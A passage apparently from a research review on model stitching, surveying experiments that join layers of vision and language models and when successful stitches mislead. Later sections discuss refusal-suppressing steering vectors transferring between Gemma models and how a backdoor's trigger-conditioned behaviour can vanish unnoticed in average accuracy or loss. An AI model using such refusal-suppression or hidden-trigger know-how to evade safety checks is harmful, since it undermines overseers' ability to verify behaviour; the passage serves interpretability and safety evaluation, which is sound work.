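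One model, CLIP, was a poor donor. CLIP is an earlier model trained on 400 million captioned images. When its first 22 layers fed DINOv2, the stitched network reached only 64.0%, below DINOv2's self-stitch. In the opposite direction, the stitched network reached 71.9%, far above CLIP's self-stitch at 60.7%. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP's layers discard details that the receiver can't restore. CLIP was still a good donor at layer 6, which fits this explanation.

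### Which differences raise the penalty

Vision networks that differ only in random seed can be stitched together with very little penalty, and so can supervised and self-supervised networks. Differences in depth within the ResNet family also seem to matter little. The penalty rises when the donor is narrower than the receiver or was trained on fewer images or for less time, and it can become negative when the donor is wider or better trained. Coarse labels and a different image collection raise the penalty mostly at deep cuts. Across these cases, the penalty depends less on how different the two networks are than on whether the donor's layers still carry the information the task requires. Few experiments have tested whether frozen layers from entirely different architectures fit together.

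A failed stitch is weaker evidence than a successful one. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that a stitched network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best possible stitch could achieve, so a failed stitch may just be badly trained. Before concluding that two networks are incompatible, a researcher should at least try a second training objective and a better starting point, and check that a self-stitch works at the same depth.

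## How well do language models fit together across sizes and families?

Stitching language models raises two problems that mostly didn't arise with image classifiers. Models of different sizes usually differ in residual stream width as well as number of layers. Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so it isn't obvious which activations a stitch should match. Most researchers have therefore started with models from one family, which share a tokenizer and much of their training data.

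### Two sizes of one family

Chen and colleagues stitched three such pairs: Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they trained the two affine maps, one up to the larger model and one down to the smaller, by direct matching. They then ran the stitched models on web text and measured next-token loss. An increase of 0.1 in this loss means that the stitched model gives the right token about 10% less probability.

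| Pair | Smaller model, intact | Larger model, intact | Smaller feeds larger | Larger feeds smaller | Larger, mapped down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

When GPT-2 small feeds GPT-2 medium, the loss is 3.08, about the same as for GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than for GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched model's performance. This makes sense because, if the small model is the donor, the receiver's later layers can't recover information that the donor never extracted from the text. If the small model is the receiver, its later layers can use only the features they learned to use, so a better donor helps little.

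However, the weaker model's ability doesn't account for the whole loss. The Gemma combination with the 2B model as donor has a loss of 3.28, far worse than the 2B model alone, so something must also go wrong at the joint. One possible cause is that the 2B model's stream has 2,304 numbers per token and the 9B model's has 3,584, so an affine map from the narrower stream can vary in at most 2,304 of the wider stream's dimensions. The last column of the table gives a rough measure of this effect. Mapping the 9B model's own activations down and back up raises its loss from 2.36 to 2.66, about a third of the increase to 3.28. For GPT-2, the same mapping adds only 0.04. The rest of the Gemma increase presumably reflects differences in what the two models have computed by that depth, or relationships that an affine map can't express.

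In all three pairs, the penalty is smaller when the larger model is the donor (0.21 instead of 0.92 for Gemma). Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with wide and narrow image classifiers, but their wide donors improved the receiver, and none of these donors did. This may be because direct matching trains the stitch only to reproduce the receiver's own activations, not to pass on anything better from the donor.

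The published version of *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) calls the representation spaces of small and large models "highly similar". The GPT-2 results support this better than the Gemma results do.

### Which features a stitch carries over

A stitch with a moderate penalty may preserve some features almost perfectly and lose others. To test this, Chen and colleagues transferred three kinds of tools between models.

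They began with sparse autoencoders. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, one can map an activation down, split it into features, reconstruct it and map the result back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a single new autoencoder for the large model. If Wₑ and W_d are the original encoder and decoder matrices, and P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, the new encoder is P↓Wₑ and the new decoder is W_dP↑, with adjusted constants. Without further training, the transferred autoencoders reconstructed activations less well than the originals. The share of variance they missed rose from 21% in Gemma 2B to 42% in Gemma 9B, and from 11% to 39% for GPT-2. But the transferred weights were a good starting point for training. On the larger Pythia model, an autoencoder that started from them needed 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance,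 even counting the small amount of computation needed for the stitch.

Chen and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Pythia model for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then applied them to the larger model's activations after mapping those activations into the smaller model's space. On most tasks, the probes did much better than a probe on random features. They did poorly on programming languages and natural languages but recovered when retrained on the same transferred features, so the information had survived the transfer even though the original decision rule no longer fitted it.

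The last test used steering vectors that change the language of a model's answers. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on tokens of that language. They mapped this vector to the other Gemma model and counted how many of that model's answers to 163 English prompts were in the target language. The table shows some of the results.

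| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly, and the Czech vector did not transfer at all. Oddly, for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the smaller model's vector worked far better in the 9B model than the 9B model's own vector. In nine of the 20 languages, the 9B model's own vector worked less than 10% of the time, so it is a poor baseline for comparison there. Averaged over all the languages, the 9B model's own vectors worked about 32% of the time and the transferred ones about 22%.

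Languages that were more common in the stitch's training data tended to transfer better. That data was mostly English web text, so it may have contained too little Czech for the stitch to learn where the Czech direction should go. If so, the failure to transfer Czech doesn't show that the two models represent it differently. Steering towards particular answer formats transferred only weakly between the chat versions of the Gemma models, perhaps because of a similar problem. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which never occur in ordinary web text. A stitch trained only on web text could fail to transfer refusal for the same reason, since researchers usually measure refusal on chat prompts.

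### Structural, semantic and functional features

Chen and colleagues also asked which features of GPT-2 small keep their role in GPT-2 medium. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They classed features that were active on every version of a sentence, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and features that were active on only some versions as semantic. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction correlated between the two models.

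Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features varied, with many transferring very well and many hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their additional dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while the way they process basic language stays similar. Harmfulness is presumably a semantic feature, so these results can't be used to predict whether it would transfer.

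A few features have a known function within the network. Two features in GPT-2 small write mainly to directions that the output layer almost ignores, which is typical of features that regulate how confident a prediction is. Both still did this after the transfer. A third feature switches off a later attention head by directing that head's attention to the first token. It did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also switched another head on, which Chen and colleagues could not explain. Three features are too few to establish a general rule.

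### A hypothesis about shared features

In the same month, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation for why such maps might work. Their hypothesis is that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, there is an affine map that approximately turns the activations at some layer of one into the activations at some layer of the other. They imagine a universal set of features, of which each model sees a projection. If u is the universal representation of an input, then, leaving out constants,

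h_S = P_S u and h_T = P_T u

where h_S and h_T are the activations of the source and target models, and each P is a matrix that projects u into a smaller space. The map from source to target is then A = P_T P_S†, which first reconstructs u from the source's activation and then applies the target's projection.

But the first step can't be exact. P_S reduces the number of dimensions, so P_S† recovers only the part of u that the source model kept. Anything the target represents but the source discarded is lost. If this hypothesis is right, a weak donor should limit a strong receiver, which is what Chen and colleagues saw.

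Bello and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence, both from the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. For the first, they took a published sparse autoencoder for each model and used a linear map to predict the 2B model's 16,384 feature vectors from the 9B model's. The error had a norm of about 114, much lower than for random matrices. This comparison is weak, though. Feature vectors in such dictionaries usually have length 1, so the whole matrix would have a norm of √16,384 = 128. A linear fit with 3,584 coefficients per column would leave an error of about 113 even if the two sets of vectors were unrelated. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger.

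The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues trained an affine map on ten million tokens, used it to move steering vectors from the 2B to the 9B model, and compared them with the 9B model's own vectors on multiple-choice questions about its behaviour. On most tasks, the effects of the two sets of vectors on the answers were closely correlated. A vector that suppresses refusal also transferred. Bello and colleagues acknowledge that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results with affine maps, and they leave open whether their own hypothesis extends to models with different tokenizers.

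### Different families, joined at the last layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, stitched together models from different families, but mostly at the last possible cut, where the donor supplies all of its layers and the receiver supplies only its output head, the final matrix that turns an activation into next-token probabilities. Because the models had different tokenizers, Gorbett and Jana trained an affine map by matching each receiver token with the donor token that ends at the same character in the text or, if there is none, the first one that ends after it.

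On a test of 100 multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 70 correctly and Llama-3-8B alone answered 58. Qwen's layers with Llama's head scored 68, ten points more than intact Llama, while Llama's layers with Qwen's head scored 48. In a second experiment, the same combinations scored 70 and 58, so small differences mean little. The combinations did better when the stronger model supplied the layers, as expected, since the layers do nearly all the computation.

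Writing longer answers was harder, but the best combinations produced coherent text that AI judges rated at 60 to 70% of the intact models' scores. Among 23 pairs with donors of at least 4 billion parameters, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split a text the same way. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in all the good pairs and at most 24% in the failures. The failures included Gemma models paired with other families. Donors with 1 billion parameters or fewer did poorly regardless of the tokenizer.

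When Gorbett and Jana repeated the exam with maps between earlier layers of Qwen and Llama, accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and rose only at the last one or two layers. They conclude that independently trained models share the geometry of their outputs but not their internal reasoning. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because they decoded the mapped activations through the receiver's output head. Unless the receiver's remaining layers ran first, even its own activations from halfway through would probably have produced nonsense. Chen and colleagues did run the remaining layers, and their maps from the middle of the network worked, though only within a family. Stitching the receiver to itself at each depth would have shown how much of the failure came from the test.

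### Learning which layers correspond

Researchers usually join layers at the same relative depth, but the best match is sometimes elsewhere. For example, Chen and colleagues' search paired the halfway point of GPT-2 small with a layer about 42% of the way through GPT-2 medium. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared models by checking which texts each layer places close together. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (about 31% of the way through) resembled layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (about 48%).

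Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a small network learn the correspondence. They used seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. Each model served as donor for each of the others, which gives 42 ordered pairs. For every prompt they recorded the activation of the last token at every layer. If X holds the donor's activations, one row per layer, their method predicts all of the receiver's layers at once:

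Z = αXW, and the prediction is Z + FF(Z)

The matrix α has a row for each receiver layer and a column for each donor layer. The weights in each row add up to 1, so each receiver layer gets a weighted average of the donor layers. An attention mechanism sets the weights, which can change with the prompt. W then translates the features in the same way for every layer, and FF is a small nonlinear network. All three parts are trained by direct matching on about a thousand prompts.

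Sudakov and colleagues scored each map on 300 new prompts, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of cases in which the predicted activations for a prompt are closer to the receiver's actual activations for that prompt than to those for any other. Precision is the share in which the closest prediction to the actual activations is the one for the same prompt. They mainly compared the results with those from the same method when each receiver layer is predicted from a single donor layer at the same relative depth.

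| | Equal depth (6 pairs) | Deeper donor (18 pairs) | Shallower donor (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, fixed relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Recall, learned layers | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Precision, fixed relative depth | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Precision, learned layers | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.962 |

Guessing would be right about once in 300 tries, so even the fixed pairing does far better than chance. Learning the layer pairing adds about 10 points of recall, with the largest gains between families. A separate linear regression for each pair of layers did worse on average, with recall between 0.54 and 0.63. This is weak evidence about affine maps in general, because a thousand prompts with one token each are too few to determine the thousands of coefficients for each receiver coordinate.

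The learned weights mostly match layers at similar relative depths, but each receiver layer draws on a band of neighbouring donor layers. When the two models have different numbers of layers, the band bends away from the line of equal relative depth around the middle of the network. Keeping only the strongest donor layer for each receiver layer lowered every retrieval score considerably, and even keeping the top few did not match the full band.

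Sudakov and colleagues infer that the correspondence is inherently many-to-many. But part of the band may have a simpler explanation. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and averaging them may just reduce noise. The method also uses the same W for all layers, so mixing layers is one of the few ways it can adapt to a particular receiver layer.

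They also argue that the correspondence depends on the prompt, since maps trained with fixed weights did worse. Their detailed results are less clear. A map that fixed the learned weights at their average over prompts had the lowest reconstruction error on 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the version that adapts to each prompt. On some other pairs, the averaged map failed badly in at least some training runs.

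Pairs that included Gemma fit worst, and their layer maps were less clearly structured. On a measure based on next-token predictions, maps into Gemma scored only 0.30 to 0.32, while the three groups of pairs averaged between 0.42 and 0.46. Unfamiliar tokenization may contribute, as in Gorbett and Jana's experiments, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sudakov and colleagues compared only the last token of each prompt.

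### What "the same layer" can mean

A layer in one model can match a band of layers in another, which limits how precisely researchers can compare where a behaviour appears in the two. Suppose refusal first appears at layer 14 of a 28-layer model and at layer 18 of a 32-layer model. Layer 14 of the first model has the same relative depth as layer 16 of the second, so refusal would seem to appear later in the second. But if layer 14 of the first model matches layers 14 to 18 of the second, the data are compatible with no difference. For the same reason, two behaviours that appear at the same relative depth need not arise at the same stage of processing.

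It is therefore safer to compare ranges of layers than single layers, and to use a learned layer map where one exists. The map should be trained on prompts similar to those being studied. Sudakov and colleagues trained theirs on general instructions, and the layers that correspond best on requests for recipes or travel advice may not correspond best on harmful requests. Claims that a behaviour sits at the same layer in Gemma as in a Llama or Qwen model need the most caution, because layers correspond least clearly between Gemma and those two families.

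## When does a working stitch mislead?

A stitched network can perform well even if the donor and the receiver represent different information. The stitch may give the receiver activations unlike those its own early layers would produce, but which happen to lead to the right answers. The two networks may also recognise inputs by different properties. Success in one direction does not show that the networks hold the same information, because the donor may have information that the receiver lacks. A single behaviour, such as refusal, may also be lost even when the average score is good.

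### Late layers in early positions

Hernandez and colleagues found that a late layer of one small ResNet could replace an early layer of another. Their stitch fed the donor's activations after layer i of I to the receiver in place of the output of its layer j of J. Accuracy was high whenever i/I was at least as large as j/J, however far apart the two layers were. Stitching early donor layers into late positions worked much less well. This is the opposite of what we would expect if late layers are more specific to the task than early ones, since a late layer should then be a poor substitute for an early one.

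Hernandez and colleagues had expected each donor layer to fit at most one or two nearby receiver layers, and they suggest two explanations for why more fit. A late donor layer has largely determined the image's class, and the stitch may only need to pass this on. Alternatively, the stitch may have found artificial activations that the receiver classifies correctly but would never produce itself. To test the second idea, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, for both task-trained stitches and stitches trained to match the receiver's activations directly. The task-trained stitches were usually further away, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

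Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence for artificial activations. They trained ten 18-layer ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then asked which layer of a network is the best donor for each of its own layers. Each layer should be its own best donor, because a stitch that changes nothing would fit perfectly. They also asked whether each layer's best match in a second network, trained from a different seed, was the layer at the same position. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer. Its chance rates are based on the number of blocks to choose from, which is 8 in the ResNets and 12 in the transformers.

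| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

With task-loss matching, only 29 of the 120 transformer layers were their own best match. Balogh and Jelasity started every stitch from the direct matching solution, which passes this test, so task training must have caused the failure. The failure may be less severe than it sounds, because if almost every layer reaches the receiver's full accuracy, tiny differences decide which one comes first. Even then, a score that is nearly the same for every layer can't show which layers correspond.

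They then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. A score of 0.5 means the detector can't tell stitched activations from the receiver's own, and a score of 1 means it always can. With task-loss matching, most scores were close to 1, even though the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. Some layers stitched to themselves also ended up with abnormal activations, although the stitch started as the identity. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the activations looked normal.

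Abnormal activations are not always a problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined experiments that change a network's activations to see what they encode. These changes can easily produce activations that the network never would. For example, if the normal activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, √2·r from its centre. Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts when they changed language models' activations using average differences or sparse autoencoders.

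They call a shift harmless if the later layers respond as they would have without it. If ψ stands for those layers and X for a set of activations, the harmless shifts v are those for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Other shifts activate pathways that the network does not normally use. The output may still be right, which would wrongly seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, or it may change only in situations the researcher did not test. Whether a shift counts as harmless therefore depends on what is in X. For example, a stitch could be harmless on every ordinary prompt and still change the model's behaviour on prompts that contain a trigger.

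### A donor that has only seen colour

Even when the receiver gets normal activations, the donor may have computed them from different features of the input. Smith and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds added. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to name digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so colour didn't help it identify the digit. They trained another ResNet to name the colour of plain patches. In the test images, each digit had its own background colour, so a network could get the right answer from either the digit or the colour.

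On these images, the digit network alone was 97.8% accurate. When it received its input from the first layers of the colour network, accuracy rose to 99.9%. The colour network alone scored 68.6%, presumably because it had never seen a digit on top of a colour, and the digit network's first layers raised this to 98.5%. A negative stitching penalty therefore doesn't show that the donor has better representations, because each of these networks would then have to be better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch itself contributes something.

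These first layers may still carry both colour and shape, whichever the networks learned to use. So Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images. Their receiver was a network trained on ordinary greyscale digits, which it classifies with 99.0% accuracy. They trained and tested the stitch only on colour patches, with each colour standing for one of the ten digits. The colour donor stitched to the digit receiver was 100% accurate at every cut.

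The experiment doesn't show that colour features are better than digit features, because the two percentages come from different tests, and telling ten flat colours apart is easier than reading handwriting. A donor with random weights also reached 100% at every cut, since colour survives random layers well. The usual control would therefore have exposed this result, but it isn't fully reliable. In a smaller convolutional network, a colour donor reached up to 97.9% in a digit receiver with a baseline of 88.2%, and untrained donors succeeded or failed depending on the random seed.

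Smith and colleagues also replaced the donor with noise. They picked one random point for each class and generated thousands of activations close to it. Stitching this noise into the digit network caused no loss of accuracy. They repeated the experiment on larger networks with 50 layers, and also stitched together networks trained for different tasks. One network classified the songs of ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Another was trained on ImageNet photographs with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape, whereas standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. The table gives accuracy in percent from the earliest cut to the last. The baseline is usually the receiver's accuracy on its own task, but for the shape network it is the accuracy on ordinary photographs, which was higher.

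| Donor and receiver | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise into ImageNet network | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Standard network into shape network | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Shape network into standard network | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

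Not every stitch works, and the misleading successes are mostly deep in the network. Photographs could replace birdsong in the birdsong network only at the last cut, just before the final classification layer. The shape network was a poor donor at every cut. Noise failed at the first two cuts, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have fixed that.

### How a stitch relabels clusters

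Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the donor's activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. The receiver's later layers assign a class to each region of their input space, so the stitch only has to move each cluster into the right region. The labels in the stitch's training data determine which region is right.

Two colours are enough to see how this works. Suppose the donor produces (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green, while the receiver's later layers answer "zero" when they get (3, 1) and "one" when they get (−1, 2). The matrix

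M = [3 1; −1 2]

turns red into a zero and green into a one. If you swap its rows, red becomes a one and green a zero. Both versions work equally well, and neither contains any information about the shape of a digit.

The same method works for more classes. Let the rows of C be the centres of the donor's clusters, and let the rows of T be the activations that should replace them. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, then M = C†T gives CM = T exactly for any choice of T. Random centres almost always meet this condition as long as there are no more classes than numbers in an activation. A 50-layer ResNet has 2,048 numbers per image just before its last layer, and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. Tight clusters of noise reached 100% there, as would be expected.

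Earlier in the network, the stitch has less freedom because it must apply the same small map at every image position. In the 18-layer ResNet, one early cut has 49 positions with 64 numbers each. Ten classes give 490 position vectors, of which at most 64 can be linearly independent, so the stitch can't send each one to an arbitrary target. It can still relabel the classes by getting close enough to the targets, but this is harder. This may partly explain why noise failed at the earliest cuts of the ImageNet network.

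Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to give every answer one digit too high, so that a picture of a 7 counts as an 8. At later cuts, the stitched network was as accurate on the shifted labels as the intact network was on the correct ones. The network must represent a 7 differently from an 8 to tell them apart, yet the stitched version treats a 7 as an 8 and still gets a perfect stitching score.

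If clustering is the explanation, blurring the clusters should make stitching harder. In one test, where the receiver was a digit network with a baseline accuracy of 98%, noise clusters with a radius of 0.5 gave 99.7% accuracy and those with a radius of 1.0 gave 96.0%. By choosing the radius, an experimenter can make meaningless noise look better than, equal to or worse than the receiver's own layers.

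A simpler stitch doesn't solve the problem either. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the stitch between a colour donor and a digit receiver. With a mild penalty, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above. Stronger penalties caused failures, but they also stopped the colour network from being stitched to itself, so they don't separate true matches from false ones.

Theory gives a reason to expect such cases. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed deep linear networks, which are simple enough to study exactly, and showed that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. Good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs do not require task-specific representations, but robustness to noise in the weights does.

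None of this shows that the successful stitches between ordinary image classifiers were false matches. Networks trained on the same photographs from different seeds may well rely on the same cues. But we would expect a high score at a late cut whether or not they do, and at an early cut even a random donor may score well. A good score is probably most informative in the middle of a network, where random donors fail and the classes have not yet separated into clusters.

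### What direct matching repairs

Direct matching uses no labels, so it can't create its own pairing between clusters. In the example of the digit network with shifted labels, it would compare the activations for a picture of a 7 with the receiver's own activations for the same picture, so the 7 would remain a 7. With colour patches, the target would be the digit network's activations for a patch without a digit, so there would be no reason for red to become a zero. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching mainly because it keeps activations normal, but they note that their evidence comes only from image classifiers.

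Direct matching can still fail to distinguish two cues that always occur together. Suppose every 0 has a red background and the donor represents only the colour. Its activation is nearly the same for all zeros, while the receiver's activations vary with the handwriting. The stitch with the smallest squared error maps red to the average of the receiver's activations for 0. The receiver will probably classify this average correctly, so the stitched network does well even though the donor never used the shape. The remaining error between the stitch's output and the receiver's activations would show that information is missing even when accuracy is high.

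In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, an earlier version of their paper on invariance-aware stitching, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) tested how easily stitches trained with different objectives learn a misleading cue. They stitched classifiers that had learned from normal images, but trained the stitch on images with a small marker that gave away the class. Stitches trained on the correct answers or on the receiver's outputs learned to use the markers and did worse on normal images. Stitches trained by direct matching mostly kept their accuracy on normal images, as did those trained by their own method, which also matches the later layers. But even stitches trained by these two methods used the markers in some cases where the networks had little in common, such as when deep layers of an ImageNet network fed a CIFAR-10 network.

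A stitch trained on the task can also create a behaviour that neither network has. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained stitches on images altered to fool classifiers, two networks with no resistance to such images appeared to gain some when joined, but they became less accurate on normal images. A stitch trained on examples of refusal might likewise make two joined models refuse even if neither does alone.

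Balogh and Jelasity treat the finding that late donor layers fit early positions as a fault of task-loss matching. But Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same pattern without using the task loss, and it became stronger as they matched more of the later layers. They conclude that late layers retain what the receiver needs. When they averaged the scores for the two directions, each layer of a network was again most similar to itself.

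### Do both networks ignore the same differences?

The colour donor uses only colour, so it represents a 3 and an 8 on the same red background almost identically. The digit receiver distinguishes those two images, but represents a 3 on red and a 3 on green almost identically. A network is called invariant to a difference it ignores. An ordinary stitching score doesn't measure invariances, because it depends only on whether the answers are correct.

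At ICML 2026, Athanasiadis and colleagues presented invariance-aware stitching. It keeps the usual requirement that the stitched network can do the task, and adds a second: inputs that produce similar activations in one network must also produce similar activations in the other. The colour donor would meet the first requirement but not the second. The researchers found that networks that relied on different cues scored as similar in deep layers under ordinary stitching, including direct matching, but their scores fell to chance under the new test.

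This is a more direct fix than changing the objective for the problem that Smith and colleagues identified. It requires finding inputs that one network can't tell apart, and the result holds only for the inputs found. The evidence so far is from image classifiers, where researchers can search for such inputs by adjusting pixels gradually. The search would be harder with text, which changes one whole token at a time. A similar test for refusal might use pairs of requests that one chat model represents almost identically and check whether another model does too.

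### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega define similarity by what each representation reveals about the task. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the two representations and Y is the correct answer, they call Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar when

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

The first equation means that anyone who knows Z₁ learns nothing more about Y from Z₂, and the second means the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, if each network makes the best possible use of its representation, both equations hold exactly when there is a perfect stitch in each direction. A single stitch establishes only one of them.

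This definition assumes the stitch can be arbitrarily complex. For a limited family of stitches, such as affine maps, the paper replaces information with usable information, which counts only what a predictor from a chosen family can extract. Training a stitch on the task loss then estimates how much usable information the donor lacks. In practice, the paper uses the smaller of the relative accuracies in the two directions. It compared layers of 58 image classifiers in 12,459 pairings and found that the two directions often gave quite different results. The experiments did not include transformers or stitching across architectures.

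The two-way rule handles the network trained on shape well. At the last cut, the standard network as donor gives a ratio of 74.3/60.2 = 1.23, which taken alone would suggest that the networks are fully compatible. The other direction gives 49.2/76.1 = 0.65, so the pair fails. (Smith and colleagues used different images for the two directions, so this is only a rough illustration.)

The rule doesn't help with the colour and digit networks. On images where each digit has its own colour, the ratios are 99.9/97.8 = 1.02 and 98.5/68.6 = 1.44, so the pair passes in both directions. This is correct by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, which is about information relevant to the task, because colour and shape contain the same information about the answer on these images.

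A more detailed task would expose more differences. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on one task guarantees similarity on any coarser task, meaning one whose answer follows from the answer to the first. They checked this on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones. Pairs of representations were nearly always at least as similar on the broad classes as on the narrow ones. Similarity on a coarser task doesn't guarantee similarity on a finer one, so two networks that match at telling animals from vehicles may still differ at telling dogs from wolves.

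If a stitched language model matched the original's next-token predictions exactly on every prompt, it would also match on refusal, because whether a model refuses follows from the text it writes. But real stitches always leave some penalty, and the average penalty doesn't show which prompts it comes from.

### A lost behaviour barely changes the average

Adversarially trained image classifiers show how a good score can hide a large difference in behaviour. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched such networks to standard ones, and the two kinds appear similar when judged by accuracy on unaltered images. Yet in experiments by Athanasiadis and colleagues, a standard 18-layer ResNet got 94.5% of unaltered images right and 0% of images altered to fool it, while an adversarially trained one got 85.5% and 40.7%. A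 researcher who tested only unaltered images would miss the second network's greater resistance to such alterations.

Rare behaviours are even easier to miss. Let p be the share of test inputs that contain a trigger, a the accuracy on all other inputs, and b the accuracy on inputs with the trigger, where the trained-in response counts as correct. Then

average accuracy = (1 − p)·a + p·b

Suppose the stitch destroys the trigger-conditioned behaviour and changes nothing else. In the worst case, b falls from 1 to 0 and the average falls by p. If the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 test inputs, p is 0.0001, so the average falls by 0.01 percentage points.

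Such a small change, about 0.01 percentage points, would go unnoticed. Bansal and colleagues considered networks compatible when stitching changed the error by up to about 3 points, 300 times as much. Chance variation is also far larger. For a network with 90% accuracy and a random test set of 10,000 inputs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 points. A test set of this size would contain one triggered input on average, and about 37% of such test sets would contain none. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the change would take 36 million inputs. The loss would be obvious in a test of 100 prompts that all contain the trigger, if the behaviour appeared on 95 of them before stitching and 5 after.

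Average loss is not much better than accuracy at detecting changes on rare texts. It has no strict upper limit, because a model can give the right token an arbitrarily low probability, but even a large rise on rare texts has little effect on the average. Suppose the loss rises by 10 on every text with the trigger, making the right tokens about 22,000 times less likely. If 1 in 10,000 texts of equal length contains the trigger, the average rises by only 0.001. By comparison, the smallest penalty that Chen and colleagues measured when they stitched language models of different sizes was about 0.21.

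Web text and exam questions barely test refusal, because they contain few requests that a chat model would decline. Researchers therefore have to score each safety behaviour on prompts that should produce it, using harmful requests for refusal and prompts containing the trigger for a backdoor. They also need comparable prompts that should not produce the behaviour, since a stitched model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

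The choice of prompts matters because refusing and complying are only two classes, and a stitch can relabel two clusters particularly easily. Suppose a researcher trains a stitch on examples of refusal in which the harmful requests all happen to be short and the harmless ones long. The stitch could connect the donor's representation of length to the receiver's refusal. To rule this out, the test should include long harmful requests and short harmless ones.

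## At what depth does refusal training take hold?

Cross-checkpoint stitching joins two versions of one model without a trained map, so the stitch can't learn to connect refusal to the wrong cue. Sharma and Trivedi used it to measure how many of a chat model's early layers they could replace with the base model's before the chat model stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Joining a model to its earlier version

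Let B₁ to Bₙ be the layers of the base model and C₁ to Cₙ those of the chat model. A cross-checkpoint stitch after layer k computes

Cₙ ∘ … ∘ Cₖ₊₁ ∘ Bₖ ∘ … ∘ B₁

The stitch stays in place for the whole response. After each new token, both models receive the text so far, and the base model's residual stream again replaces the chat model's after layer k. The base model's early layers therefore process the response as well as the request.

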